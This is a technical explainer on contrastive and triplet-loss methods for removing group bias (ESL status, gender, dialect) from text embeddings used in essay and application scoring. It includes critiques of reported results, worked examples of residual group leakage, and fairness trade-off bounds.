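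The November version uses a per-source average, which is the mean of the QWKs calculated separately for each collection. This can be much lower than a single QWK calculated over all essays. Suppose two collections of equal size each have an average squared difference of 0.28 between machine and human scores, and 1.0 after shuffling. QWK is 0.72 in each, and so is the average. If both the raters and the machine score the second collection one point higher than the first, pooling the essays raises the shuffled difference to 1.5 but leaves the observed one at 0.28, so QWK rises to 0.81. The increase comes entirely from the score gap between the collections, since agreement within each is unchanged. The per-source average is therefore the better measure for a study of two collections with different rubrics.

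So 0.792 and 0.728 could both be correct for the same scorer. But a new way of averaging would normally also change the figure after retraining, which stayed at 0.756 even though the number of triplets had doubled.

Other results on ASAP 2.0 do not show which baseline is more representative. Ormerod and Kehat tested two other encoders and got QWKs of 0.784 with XLNet and 0.798 with Longformer, while Ch'ng and Chua got 0.727 with DistilBERT. Either baseline would be unremarkable beside these results, and a baseline that averages in ELLIPSE is not directly comparable with them.

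The last row of the table is the more serious problem. In January, Fan and Yun trained with native anchors only and reduced the gap from 0.103 to 0.062. In November, they list the same arrangement as an ablation (a rerun with one component removed), but there it cuts the gap by 21.4 percent, to about 0.081, and only the two-way version reaches 0.062. They do not reconcile these results in either text. A developer could do without ESL anchors according to the January figures, but in the November figures those anchors account for nearly half the benefit.

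### Strong essays from both groups lost marks

A gap between two groups can close because the lower group rises or because the higher group falls. The January version includes the average errors that show which happened. These are for essays that humans scored above 0.8:

| | Native | ESL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | −0.01 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| After retraining | −0.27 | −0.33 | 0.06 |
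| Change | −0.26 | −0.22 | |

Retraining lowered the scores of both groups. On the 1 to 6 scale, the retrained model scored strong native essays about 1.3 points too low and strong ESL essays about 1.6 points too low. Before retraining, the ESL essays had been about half a point too low. The gap between the groups narrowed because native writers' scores fell slightly more. A strong ESL writer facing a fixed pass mark would have been better off with the original model.

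Fan and Yun acknowledged in January that compressed scores explain part of the gain. Compression bunches the model's scores towards the middle of the scale, which shrinks every difference between high scores, including unfair ones. A rough calculation suggests that compression could explain the whole gain. Suppose the strong essays average 0.9 in human scores, and take 0.39, the average in ASAP 2.0, as the middle. The native essays' average machine score fell from 0.89 to 0.63, so its distance from the middle shrank from 0.50 to 0.24, which is 48 percent of what it was. If the ESL essays' distance had shrunk by the same factor, the gap between the two groups would have fallen from 0.10 to about 0.05. The measured gap was 0.06. On these assumptions, compression that ignored the writer's group would have reduced the gap at least as much as the triplets did.

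A scorer can fail badly on the essays this study is about and still have a respectable QWK. Shrinking all scores to 48 percent of their distance from the middle would lower QWK to roughly 0.6, so most of the compression must have been near the top of the scale, where there are few essays. If the 6.5 percent of essays with a 5 or a 6 each came out 1.3 points too low, QWK would fall by about 0.06. If only the 6s did, it would fall by less than 0.01.

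The small error for native writers before retraining is also surprising. QWK indicates how strongly a scorer should pull extreme essays towards the average. If the scorer explains a share R² of the variation in human scores, then

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2R^2}{1+R^2}, \qquad \text{average error at human score } s \approx -(1-R^2)(s-\bar{s})$$

where s̄ is the average human score. A QWK of 0.792 corresponds to an R² of about 0.66, and essays averaging 0.9 should then come out roughly 0.17 too low. The reported error was −0.01 for native writers and −0.11 for ESL writers. At a QWK of 0.756, the expected error is about −0.20, so the loss of accuracy alone would lower top scores by only two or three hundredths. The reported drop is around ten times that. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and may be off at the end of the scale, but probably not by that much.

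In the November version, Fan and Yun report a shift of about −0.03. This is compatible with the January errors only if it covers a different set of essays. The average over all essays could be that small even if the few at the top were scored a quarter of the scale too low. If −0.03 refers to the strong essays, the models in the two versions behave very differently despite having exactly the same gap. A testing agency would first need to find out which essays the figure covers, because a scorer that is 0.03 too low needs a minor adjustment, while one that is 0.27 too low cannot identify good writing.

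### Comparisons and ablations in the later version

The November version also sets the method against three alternatives. Each one leaves out a different part of the idea.

The simplest alternative is reweighting. It uses no triplets and does not try to bring the embeddings of equally good essays together, so it is the natural way to test whether the embedding space needs rearranging at all. Adversarial training changes the embeddings, but its basic form has no mechanism for bringing an ESL essay closer to a native essay with the same score.

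FairFil, an earlier contrastive method designed around rewritten copies of the same text, is the most similar to Fan and Yun's method. They include it without score matching. This comparison is the most informative of the three because score matching distinguishes their method from contrastive training in general.

The high-score gap alone is a poor way to rank these methods, because any method that makes strong essays harder to tell apart from average ones will narrow it. A model that gave every essay the same score would narrow it to almost nothing, because two groups of essays with the same human scores would then have the same average error. A fair ranking needs each group's average error alongside the gap, and preferably a comparison at equal compression. This could be done by stretching each model's scores until strong native essays have the same average error under every method, then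 measuring how far the ESL essays still lag. For the January model, stretching the strong native essays' scores back to their old level would turn the gap of 0.06 into about 0.13, larger than the original 0.10.

Fan and Yun also vary the margin, the match radius and the direction of the triplets. The direction ablation is the most informative, with a fall from 39.9 to 21.4 percent. This result also fits the geometry, since using only native anchors can leave a good ESL essay closer to weak essays than to equally good ones.

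The match radius is harder to interpret, because varying it tests both how strict the matching should be and how many pairs should mix essays scored on different rubrics. Within ASAP 2.0, every radius below 0.2 selects the same pairs, so any effect of changing the radius within that range must involve ELLIPSE. With ELLIPSE's overall scores, a radius of 0.02 allows almost no matches between the collections. A radius of 0.03 lets an ASAP 3 match an ELLIPSE 2.5, and an ASAP 4 match a 3.5. At 0.05, an ASAP 5 can also match an ELLIPSE 4.

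The effect of a margin depends on the scale of the embeddings, so the best value found for this encoder may not suit another one.

The later version reports the gap at more than one cut-off for "high-scoring", including 0.80 and 0.85. This is a sensible check on a result that rests on few essays, but the scores are too coarse for it to reveal much. No ASAP 2.0 score lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and no overall ELLIPSE score lies between 0.75 and 0.875. If the 0.80 cut-off includes the ASAP essays that scored 5, raising it to 0.85 removes all of them, so the two rows compare quite different sets of essays. Otherwise, both cut-offs select the same essays.

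Fan and Yun also changed their stated aim. In the November version, they say they do not seek to erase group information. This fits their evidence better than the January aim did, because neither version tests whether someone could still identify ESL writers from the embeddings.

### The 214 corrected essays

In the abstract of the later version, Fan and Yun also write that the method succeeded in "disentangling valid syntactic complexity from surface-level grammatical errors". By their account, the original model had treated long, elaborate ESL sentences as mistakes, and retraining taught it the difference. They base this explanation on an analysis of 214 "corrected" essays, which they selected because the scores rose after retraining.

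That selection makes the analysis weak evidence. Suppose retraining had changed every score by a random amount unrelated to the writing. Some scores would still have gone up, and those essays would tend to be ones that the first model had marked too harshly, because an unusually low score is more likely to be followed by a higher one. The increases would look like corrections of unfair scores even though the model had learned nothing about syntax.

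A useful test of the explanation would compare the 214 essays with essays that had the same human score and the same original machine score but did not gain. Finding complex sentences in the 214 essays would not help much by itself, because good essays usually contain them. If complex sentences are more common among the essays that gained, but grammatical errors are not, the explanation has some support. It would have more if, across all ESL essays, the size of the change in score rose with sentence complexity when error rates were held constant.

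The most direct test would be to combine short sentences in a set of ESL essays into longer ones, without adding errors, and score both versions with both models. The original model should penalise the longer sentences and the retrained one should not. A second set, with added article and agreement errors but unchanged sentence structure, would show whether the retrained model still responds to grammatical errors. If it does not, its scores may have risen because it no longer accounts for errors that human raters are supposed to count under the rubric.

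The January averages are another reason for caution. Strong ESL essays lost 0.22 on average in that version, so any strong essay that gained was an exception. Any explanation of why 214 essays went up must also cover why the typical strong essay went down, because a school would hear from the students whose scores fell.

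## What changes when the positive is a rewritten copy of the same text?

A developer can also write the positive instead of searching for one. For example, a program can swap only the gendered words in a cover letter, changing "She ran her school's robotics club" to "He ran his school's robotics club." Training then pulls the embeddings of the two letters together. This counterfactual rewrite requires no human scores and no record of the writer's group, since the program only has to find the words to swap.

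Score matching pairs two texts that share nothing but a score. Fan and Yun's matching rule would accept an essay on driverless cars and an essay on school uniforms, so the pull acts on topic, length and style as well as on signs of first language. If the software draws the positive at random from the other group's essays with the same score, the average squared distance splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert A-P\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_{\text{native}}-\mu_{\text{ESL}}\rVert^2 + V_{\text{native}} + V_{\text{ESL}}$$

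Here μ is a group's average embedding at that score and V is the spread of its embeddings around that average. Training can shorten the distances by shrinking the spread, for example by discarding topic information, without bringing the group averages closer together. The two copies in a counterfactual pair have the same topic, length and argument, so the whole distance between them comes from the swapped words.

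Bringing the copies together also limits how differently a scorer can treat them. For a scoring head that computes a weighted sum with weights w, the two scores can differ by at most

$$|\hat{s}-\hat{s}'| = |w\cdot(h-h')| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

If w has length 0.05 and the copies are 0.4 apart, swapping the words can change the score by no more than 0.02.

### Contrastive word pairs: a second task instead of negatives

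Training only to pull copies together can make the encoder collapse, because giving every text the same embedding would put all copies at distance zero. Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, prevented this with a second training task. They chose 11 sets of words such as "girl" and "boy", collected 20,000 news sentences that contained them, and made a copy of each sentence with only that word swapped. The loss that pulls the copies together is the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, with no margin and no negative.

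Training alternates between this loss and either predicting hidden words, as in pretraining, or the model's eventual task. A collapsed encoder would fail at both. More gender information stayed in the embeddings when Kenneweg and colleagues took fewer debiasing steps per pretraining step. Applying the loss during both pretraining and fine-tuning lowered accuracy on three language tasks by an average of 1.3 percent, but it did not reliably remove all gender information. In essay scoring, the natural second task would be predicting the human scores.

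### FairFil: a filter on a frozen encoder

An earlier method, *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021), kept the meaning by using other sentences as negatives. It left BERT unchanged and trained a one-layer network to filter its embeddings. This design could suit an institution that buys embeddings from a supplier and cannot retrain the encoder.

For each sentence, a program makes a copy with the gendered words swapped, so "he" becomes "she" and "his" becomes "her". The filter processes both versions, and the InfoNCE loss is lower when the sentence's own copy is easier to pick out from the 128 copies in the batch. If the filter gave every sentence the same output, the chance of picking the right copy would be only 1 in 128. Gendered words don't help identify the right copy, because they are reversed in it.

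The InfoNCE loss does not force the filter to discard gender, however, as long as the rest of the sentence is enough to identify the copy. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a penalty on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if it reveals nothing:

$$L = -\hat{I}(d;d') + \beta\,\hat{I}(d;w)$$

The filtered embeddings of the sentence and its copy are d and d′, w here is the embedding of a gendered word in the sentence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hats mark estimates, because nobody can compute the exact values from a sample of texts.

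Cheng and colleagues measured the effect with an association test, which checks, for example, whether sentences with male names lie closer to sentences about careers than to sentences about family, and whether the same holds for female names. The effect size is the difference between the male and female results divided by the standard deviation. The average effect size over six such tests fell from 0.354 in BERT to 0.150 with the filter, or to 0.179 with the filter but without the mutual-information penalty. An earlier method that subtracts a gender direction from the embeddings reached 0.256.

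*MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) left the association test out of its main comparison because the test's results can vary widely between identical runs and do not reliably predict how fairly a model performs a task. The paper also rebuilt FairFil, without the penalty, and tested it on StereoSet, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions. StereoSet's language-modelling score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a sensible word to an irrelevant one. The rebuilt FairFil scored 44.85, which is no better than guessing, while BERT scored 84.17.

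That figure, 44.85, is a poor guide to what FairFil would do to essay scores, though TriCon-Fair (2025) repeats it in a results table as evidence that FairFil ruins a model's fluency. The filter changes the vectors that BERT's word-prediction layer receives, and nobody had retrained that layer to match. When He et al. did retrain the model, on eight ordinary language tasks, FairFil averaged 80.9 and BERT 81.8. An essay-scoring head would likewise be trained on the filtered embeddings.

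### TriCon-Fair, step by step

*TriCon-Fair* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined a counterfactual positive with a specially written negative. Its sentences came from CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the words naming a social group. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyped than the other.

1. **Anchor.** The more stereotyped sentence, for instance "My sister never could read a map." (This example is invented.)
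2. **Positive.** The other sentence in the pair: "My brother never could read a map."
3. **Negative.** A language model writes a fluent variant that reinforces the stereotype but changes a central part of the meaning, such as a profession or an ability: "My sister never could do arithmetic." If that fails, the software takes a sentence about a different kind of bias.
4. **Filtering.** Automatic checks confirm that the anchor and the positive differ in the group words and otherwise mean the same, and reject toxic sentences.

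The anchor has the same group and stereotype as the negative, and the same statement as the positive. An encoder that placed sentences mainly by the group they mention would wrongly put the anchor closer to the negative than to the positive.

The loss replaces the hinge, which cuts off at zero, with two logistic terms:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_+-m_p}{\tau}\right) - \beta\log\!\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_--m_n}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

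Here s₊ and s₋ are the anchor's cosine similarities to the positive and the negative, β weights the negative term, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lyu and colleagues set the temperature τ to 0.05, the positive margin to 0.5 and the negative margin to 0.2. They add an ordinary language-modelling loss with equal weight so that the model keeps learning to predict words.

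The loss has two terms so that the pull toward the positive depends only on s₊ and the push away from the negatives only on s₋. In a hinge loss or InfoNCE, both depend on how the positive compares with the negatives.

With these settings, decoupling means that the positive term mostly stops the copies from drifting apart and does little to remove a small remaining difference between them. Suppose the positive starts at a similarity of 0.95, which is plausible for two sentences that differ in one word, and the negative at 0.90. A hinge loss with a cosine margin of 0.2 would still pull the positive at full strength. In the two-part loss, the pull is about one ten-thousandth of its maximum, while the push is almost at full strength. The pull reaches 12 percent of its maximum only when the similarity drops to 0.6, and half at 0.5. A developer who wanted "he" and "she" versions to get practically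 the same score would need a positive margin much closer to 1.

### StereoSet results and ablations

StereoSet asks a model to fill a blank with a stereotyped word, an anti-stereotyped word or an irrelevant one. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped word to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. A combined score, ICAT, multiplies the language-modelling score by min(SS, 100 − SS)/50, where SS is the stereotype score. It reaches 100 for a fluent model with no preference. The results for BERT and GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, were:

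| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Language modelling | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 | 57.03 | 59.70 | 84.17 | 69.02 |
| BERT + TriCon-Fair | 55.68 | 56.82 | 57.13 | 82.89 | 72.05 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 | 58.90 | 63.26 | 91.01 | 69.90 |
| GPT-2 + TriCon-Fair | 55.43 | 57.33 | 58.31 | 90.58 | 77.86 |

The gender scores improved most, and BERT's race score hardly moved. On GPT-2, TriCon-Fair had the best ICAT of the seven models compared. On BERT it came third, behind Self-Debias at 72.37 and MABEL at 73.07. MABEL's figure covers only gender, while TriCon-Fair's is an average across gender, race and religion. For gender alone, TriCon-Fair's ICAT would be about 73.5.

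Lyu and colleagues also tested the BERT version with parts of the method removed. Replacing the triplet loss with a pairwise one raised the gender score from 55.68 to 57.12, so the purpose-written negative appears to help. Removing the language-modelling loss barely changed the gender score (55.50) but lowered the language-modelling score to 80.10.

The contribution of the language-modelling loss is uncertain because the ablation text and the main table report different scores for the full BERT model. The text gives a language-modelling score of 84.17 and an ICAT of 72.30, while the table gives 82.89 and 72.05. The 84.17 is exactly the score of untreated BERT, which suggests a copying error. It is also inconsistent with the ICAT in the text, because combining it with the gender score of 55.68 gives 74.6. The loss adds 2.8 points to the language-modelling score if the table is right, or 4.1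 if the text is. The full model beats both reduced versions either way, but Lyu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, and the 1.4-point difference in gender score is small enough for such variation to matter.

All of these figures measure which words a model rates as more likely to fill a blank. They are evidence that training on rewritten copies weakens stereotypes, but a system that scores applications does a different task, and these triplets contain no information about text quality.

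*SALAD* (2025) uses a triplet margin loss with a counterfactual copy as the negative, because the rewriter changes the words that determine the correct label. An essay scorer could use rewritten copies for both the positive and the negative. The positive would be the essay with its gendered words swapped, and the negative would be the essay with its argument damaged. The writer's style and topic would be almost the same in the original and both copies.

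### Content-conditional debiasing: equal distance from a neutral copy

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, deliberately keep some group information. A text about a father raising a child should, in their view, still have an embedding that reflects the father. They use a large language model to write a male, a female and a neutral version of each text, and train the encoder to put the male and female versions equally far from the neutral one:

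$$\lVert f(S_{\text{male}})-f(S_{\text{neutral}})\rVert = \lVert f(S_{\text{female}})-f(S_{\text{neutral}})\rVert$$

A second loss keeps the neutral embedding close to where the original encoder put it, which preserves the meaning and gives the other two versions a stable reference point. On StereoSet, debiasing lowered the larger BERT model's language-modelling score from 86.3 to 82.9 with this loss and to 64.4 without it. With the loss, the gender stereotype score improved from 59.7 to 54.9.

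A scoring head can give the male and female versions different scores even when both are equally distant from the neutral text. Suppose the neutral text is at 0 on some axis, the male version at −3 and the female version at 3. Both are 3 away from the neutral text, but a head with a weight of 0.01 on that axis would score the female version 0.06 higher. Deng and colleagues prove that equal distance amounts to independence between gender and content, but their proof treats probability as a function of distance alone, regardless of direction. That suits search engines, which rank documents by their distance from a query. A scoring head also uses direction, so the two versions need to coincide, or at least differ only in ways that don't affect the score.

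### What a word list cannot change

Every method so far depends on the quality of the rewrites. Programs that swap words using a dictionary ignore context and tend to produce ungrammatical text, as *FairFlow* (2024) points out. For example, "her" has to become "him" in one sentence and "his" in another. In languages such as Spanish and German, nouns and adjectives can change form too.

Large language models handle grammar better, but they also make mistakes. In Deng and colleagues' data, only 83 percent of the sets written by Gemini and 82 percent of those written by ChatGPT passed an automatic check that all three versions had the intended gender. The choice of rewriter also affected the results of a small search test, in which half the results should be male-oriented. The male-oriented share deviated from 0.5 by an average of 0.16 for untreated BERT, 0.11 after training on Gemini's rewrites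 and 0.29 after training on dictionary swaps.

A grammatical swap can still change the meaning. One of Deng and colleagues' examples turns a sentence about Rwanda's record number of female legislators into one about male legislators. In a CV, "first woman to lead the department" is an achievement, while "first man to lead the department" usually isn't. Pulling such a copy towards the original teaches the encoder to ignore something a fair reader would count. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage by language models, excluded 22 cases from its gender swaps because they involved pregnancy or sex-specific complaints. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether race or gender matters to a correct answer, and trained for consistent answers only where it doesn't.

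Listed words are only some of the signs of a group. Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume that bias comes only from the sensitive words in a sentence. But *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) describes dialects as differing from the standard language in sentence structure and sound as well as vocabulary. Topics can also signal a group, such as the sports or volunteer work an applicant mentions. Both copies of a text share all of these features, so pulling their embeddings together doesn't train the model to remove them.

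Training on rewrites can still leave a gap in scores. Suppose a scoring head learns from its training data to score women 0.10 lower than men for equally good applications, using gendered words. Suppose also that the groups are the same size and that writing style predicts gender correctly 80 percent of the time. Training on rewrites removes the signal from gendered words, and a new head then learns to use style. It scores an application in the style typical of women 0.06 lower than one in the style typical of men, and women still average 0.036 lower than men. Swapping the pronouns in an application doesn't change its score, so the usual counterfactual test would not detect the gap.

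Redacting more words does not solve this. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) could still predict gender from German résumés after removing names and neutralising gendered forms. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) notes that heavier redaction also deletes job-relevant content.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English that human annotators had rewritten in Standard American English. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rate both versions the same on 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness. When the model rated each tweet separately, the differences between the two versions' ratings shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. When it rated the versions side by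 side, the differences shrank for four traits and grew for eight. This is only indirect evidence about triplets, because the training acted on the model's ratings rather than directly on its embeddings, but it suggests that good rewrites are not enough by themselves to remove dialect bias.

A scoring head may still pick up the difference between the two versions even when their embeddings are already close together. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), an embedding model gave dialect versions of a sentence higher similarity scores with the Standard American English original than it gave translations or other altered versions. But two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are still 0.2 apart, and a scoring head can use that difference if it points in the same direction for most pairs.

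Even a perfect rewriter can't always remove signs of ESL writing without changing the essay's quality. The school essay from the first example contains "tired student learns nothing from first lesson". Adding the two missing articles removes the sign of an ESL writer, but it also improves the essay under any rubric that counts grammar. Pulling the embeddings of the original and the corrected copy together would teach the encoder to ignore missing articles. Score matching avoids this because raters have already weighed the missing articles against everything else in the essay.

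The only direct comparison of a FairFil-style baseline with score matching on essays is in the November version of Fan and Yun's paper. The baseline narrowed the high-score gap exactly as much as score-matched triplets with only native anchors, with nearly the same accuracy (a QWK of 0.739 against 0.741). Score matching did better only when Fan and Yun added ESL anchors. They do not explain what the baseline used as the positive, and no list of word swaps could turn a native essay into an ESL one.

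## What can the loss leave behind even when training succeeds?

A triplet loss can fall to zero on every triplet while the writer's group stays perfectly readable from the embedding. Suppose an encoder gives each essay just two numbers:

$$h = (10 \times \text{quality},\ \text{group})$$

Quality is the human score from 0 to 1, and group is 0 for native writers and 1 for ESL writers. A native writer's essay with a score of 0.8 lies at (8, 0), and an equally good ESL essay at (8, 1), so the positive is 1 unit from the anchor. Fan and Yun require a negative's score to differ by at least 0.2. An essay with a score of 0.6 lies at (6, 0) or (6, 1), which is at least 2 units away. With their margin of 1, the loss is

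$$L = \max(0,\ 1 - 2 + 1) = 0$$

The same is true of every other triplet, whichever group the anchor comes from, so training has nothing left to correct. Yet the group can still be identified without error from the second number.

The triplets allow this because they never compare the positive with an equally good essay from the anchor's own group. These are the distances from the native writer's essay:

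| Other essay | Distance |
|---|---|
| Native, 0.8 | 0 |
| ESL, 0.8 | 1 |
| Native, 0.6 | 2 |
| ESL, 0.6 | 2.24 |

Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues described this failure for image classifiers in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022). They count an ordering like the one in the table as bias, even though it satisfies the margin condition.

### Meeting a larger margin by stretching the quality axis

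To generalise the example, multiply quality by k and group by c. The hardest triplet to satisfy has a negative from the anchor's own group with a score 0.2 away. Its loss is zero when

$$0.2k \ge c + \alpha$$

With a group offset c of 1, k must be at least 10 for a margin of 1, 15 for a margin of 2, and 30 for a margin of 5. An encoder can therefore meet a larger margin by stretching the quality axis, without bringing the groups closer together. In Fan and Yun's January version, doubling the margin to 2 did not narrow the high-score gap further, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

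Zero loss does guarantee that changing the writer's group moves an essay less than changing its quality by one point on the 1 to 6 scale, because dividing the condition by k gives c/k ≤ 0.2 − α/k. If the groups start out two points apart, training has to bring them to less than one point apart to reach zero loss.

Training can stop before it removes the group offset completely. Suppose gradient descent adjusts k and c directly, using only the hardest triplets and starting from k = 10 and c = 3. Each step lowers c five times as much as it raises k. The loss reaches zero at c ≈ 1.08 and k ≈ 10.4, and training stops there. The group offset is almost two-thirds smaller, but the group coordinate identifies the group as reliably as before.

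In real embeddings, the group coordinate would also vary within each group. If that variation is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the groups are the same size, the best guess of a text's group from this coordinate is right with probability Φ(c/(2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With c = 1 and σ = 0.5, that probability is 84 percent, and it stays at 84 percent if training halves both c and σ. Moving the groups closer together reduces leakage only if the spread within each group shrinks proportionally less.

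Keeping all embeddings within a fixed region limits the stretching. If the quality axis can be no longer than 2 units, a difference of 0.2 in score covers at most 0.4 units, so a margin of 0.3 leaves room for a group offset of at most 0.1. In *A Fair Classifier Embracing Triplet Collapse*, Martzloff, Posocco and Ferré (2023) compared bounded and unbounded spaces using tabular personal data rather than text. Their network received the person's race or sex as an input, and in the runs described here they chose triplets by outcome alone. They then used AUC to measure how well a classifier could recover the group from the embedding. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

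On law school data with a margin of 100, the AUC for race was 0.963 in an unbounded space and 0.768 in a bounded one, while the AUC for passing the bar exam was 0.953 in both. On census data in a bounded space, raising the margin from 0 to 1 and then to 3 lowered the AUC for sex from 0.888 to 0.792 and then to 0.679. The AUC for income rose from 0.891 to 0.918 and then fell to 0.861, so the largest margin also removed some useful information.

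A margin of 100 gave the same census results as a margin of 3. No two points in that space have a squared distance above 2, so no triplet can meet either margin, and raising the margin from 3 to 100 only adds a constant to the loss. Martzloff and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and found that results varied with the network's starting weights. Their figures support the argument about stretching but give little indication of how large the effect would be for essays.

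### How a scoring head can use the leftover coordinate

Whether a scoring head uses the group coordinate depends on how accurately the rest of the embedding records quality. In the construction, the first number equals the human score on every essay, so the best weight on the group coordinate is zero. For new essays, an encoder can only estimate that score, so the best weight may not be zero.

Suppose a school fits a new head to its own students' essays, and the estimate is as noisy as *q* was in the first example, with the missing articles. With the same group averages as there, the head with the smallest average squared error is

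$$\hat{s} = 0.3 + 0.05h_1 - 0.1h_2$$

This head deducts 0.1 from every ESL writer's score, as in the first example, so the triplet training has made no difference to them on these essays.

A smaller offset makes the shortcut harder to learn, but not impossible. If the groups differ by only 0.01 on the second coordinate, a head needs a weight of −10 to deduct 0.1. A head trained briefly, or with a penalty on large weights, may never reach that weight. In their January version, Fan and Yun trained a linear head for five passes through the data with the encoder frozen, which gives some protection against the shortcut. A developer who trains the encoder's upper layers along with the head loses that protection, because those layers can enlarge the offset again if that improves the predicted scores.

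### Independence overall and at equal quality

Deleting the second number leaves only quality, which achieves conditional removal but not unconditional removal. With G for the writer's group and s for the human score, the two requirements are

$$\text{overall: } \Pr(G \mid h) = \Pr(G) \qquad\qquad \text{at equal quality: } \Pr(G \mid h, s) = \Pr(G \mid s)$$

In the earlier example of two equally large groups, where 60 percent of native writers' essays and 30 percent of ESL essays are good, someone who knows only an essay's quality can guess the writer's group correctly 65 percent of the time. An embedding that keeps only quality therefore fails the overall requirement, but it meets the requirement at equal quality because it adds nothing to what the score already reveals. With or without the embedding, guessing "native" for a good essay is right 67 percent of the time, and guessing "ESL"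 for a poor essay is right 64 percent of the time.

The baseline for measuring leakage therefore depends on the requirement. In Martzloff and colleagues' law school data, 92 percent of white and 72 percent of non-white candidates passed the bar exam. An embedding that recorded only who passed would give an AUC of 0.60 for race. Their AUC of 0.768 is 0.17 above that level and 0.27 above the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

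In *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022) chose to require independence from group only among texts of equal quality, using the correct label in place of the score. They did so partly because overall independence conflicts with accuracy.

### What overall independence costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a number on that cost. If a yes-or-no predictor says yes equally often in both groups, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates:

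$$\text{Err}_{\text{native}} + \text{Err}_{\text{ESL}} \ge |0.6 - 0.3| = 0.3$$

Suppose a scorer calls 45 percent of the essays in each group good. It must then call at least 15 percent of the native writers' essays poor when they are good, and at least 15 percent of the ESL essays good when they are poor. If it calls 60 percent good instead, it could label all the native writers' essays correctly, but it would mislabel at least 30 percent of the ESL essays. Whatever percentage it uses for both groups, at least one group has an error rate of 15 percent or more.

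The same argument works for scores on a scale. If human scores average 0.6 for native writers and 0.4 for ESL writers, but the machine gives both groups the same average, the two groups' average absolute errors must add up to at least 0.2.

Zhao and Gordon also proved a version for embeddings that still contain some group information. It subtracts the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With groups of equal size, someone who guesses as well as possible with accuracy p faces a total variation distance of 2p − 1. In the 60 and 30 percent example, this gives:

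| Best possible accuracy in guessing the group | Smallest possible sum of error rates |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.30 |

On such data, any training method that pushes a probe's accuracy below 65 percent must therefore produce some wrong labels. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) contrasts this with accuracy parity, which requires only that both groups have the same error rate. A perfect scorer meets that requirement even when the groups' true rates differ.

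For a scorer that already makes many mistakes, the bound may not matter much. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict high incomes, which 31 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women in their data had. If the predictions were exactly independent of sex, the error rates for men and women would have to add up to at least 0.197, the difference between those percentages. The sum was already 0.275 before any attempt to remove group information. Adversarial training cut the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the sum of the error rates only to 0.295. Making the adversarial term ten times as strong reduced the difference only slightly more, to 0.028, but raised the sum to 0.360.

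### What exact alignment would achieve

The two-number construction works because the loss is zero once the margin is met. If training instead brought every score-matched pair to the same point, every native writer's essay with a score of 0.8 would coincide with every ESL essay with that score, so the native writers' essays with that score would also coincide with one another. The embedding would then contain only the score. It would be independent of group among essays of equal quality, but not overall.

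Exact alignment is less destructive if the two members of a pair have more in common. In a theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, every observation is a smooth, reversible combination of content and style. The members of a pair have identical content but differ in style, like a photograph and a recoloured copy. The encoder g minimises

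$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the two versions. If the embedding depended on style, some pairs would lie apart, so minimising this term removes style. H is entropy, which is highest when the embeddings fill the available space evenly. An encoder that dropped some of the content could not reach the highest entropy without encoding style, so at the minimum the embedding contains all of the content and nothing else.

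Even when training succeeds, style may be predictable from content. In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues recovered nearly all of the content. The embedding explained 7 percent of the variation in style when style was independent of content, but 80 percent when style depended on it.

Score-matched essays break several of the theorem's assumptions, most importantly that both members of a pair have exactly the same content. A letter and its copy with swapped pronouns nearly meet this assumption, but essays matched only on score differ in topic and argument. Under the theorem, these differences would count as style to remove. The essays' quality is also only approximately equal, because human raters disagree.

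The theorem also requires style to vary by small amounts around its current value. Fan and Yun always take the positive from the other group, so a pair may never differ only slightly in how strongly the writing suggests a first language. The theorem requires continuous variables too, but group membership is a category and the scores come in steps. The proof also assumes unlimited data, an encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss, and an embedding exactly as large as the content requires. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made the embedding larger, the encoder also encoded style, since that increased entropy. If a single score is the only content, a 768-dimensional embedding is much larger than the content requires.

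The triplet margin loss does not meet the theorem's conditions either, because it has no entropy term and does not require the members of a pair to have the same embedding.

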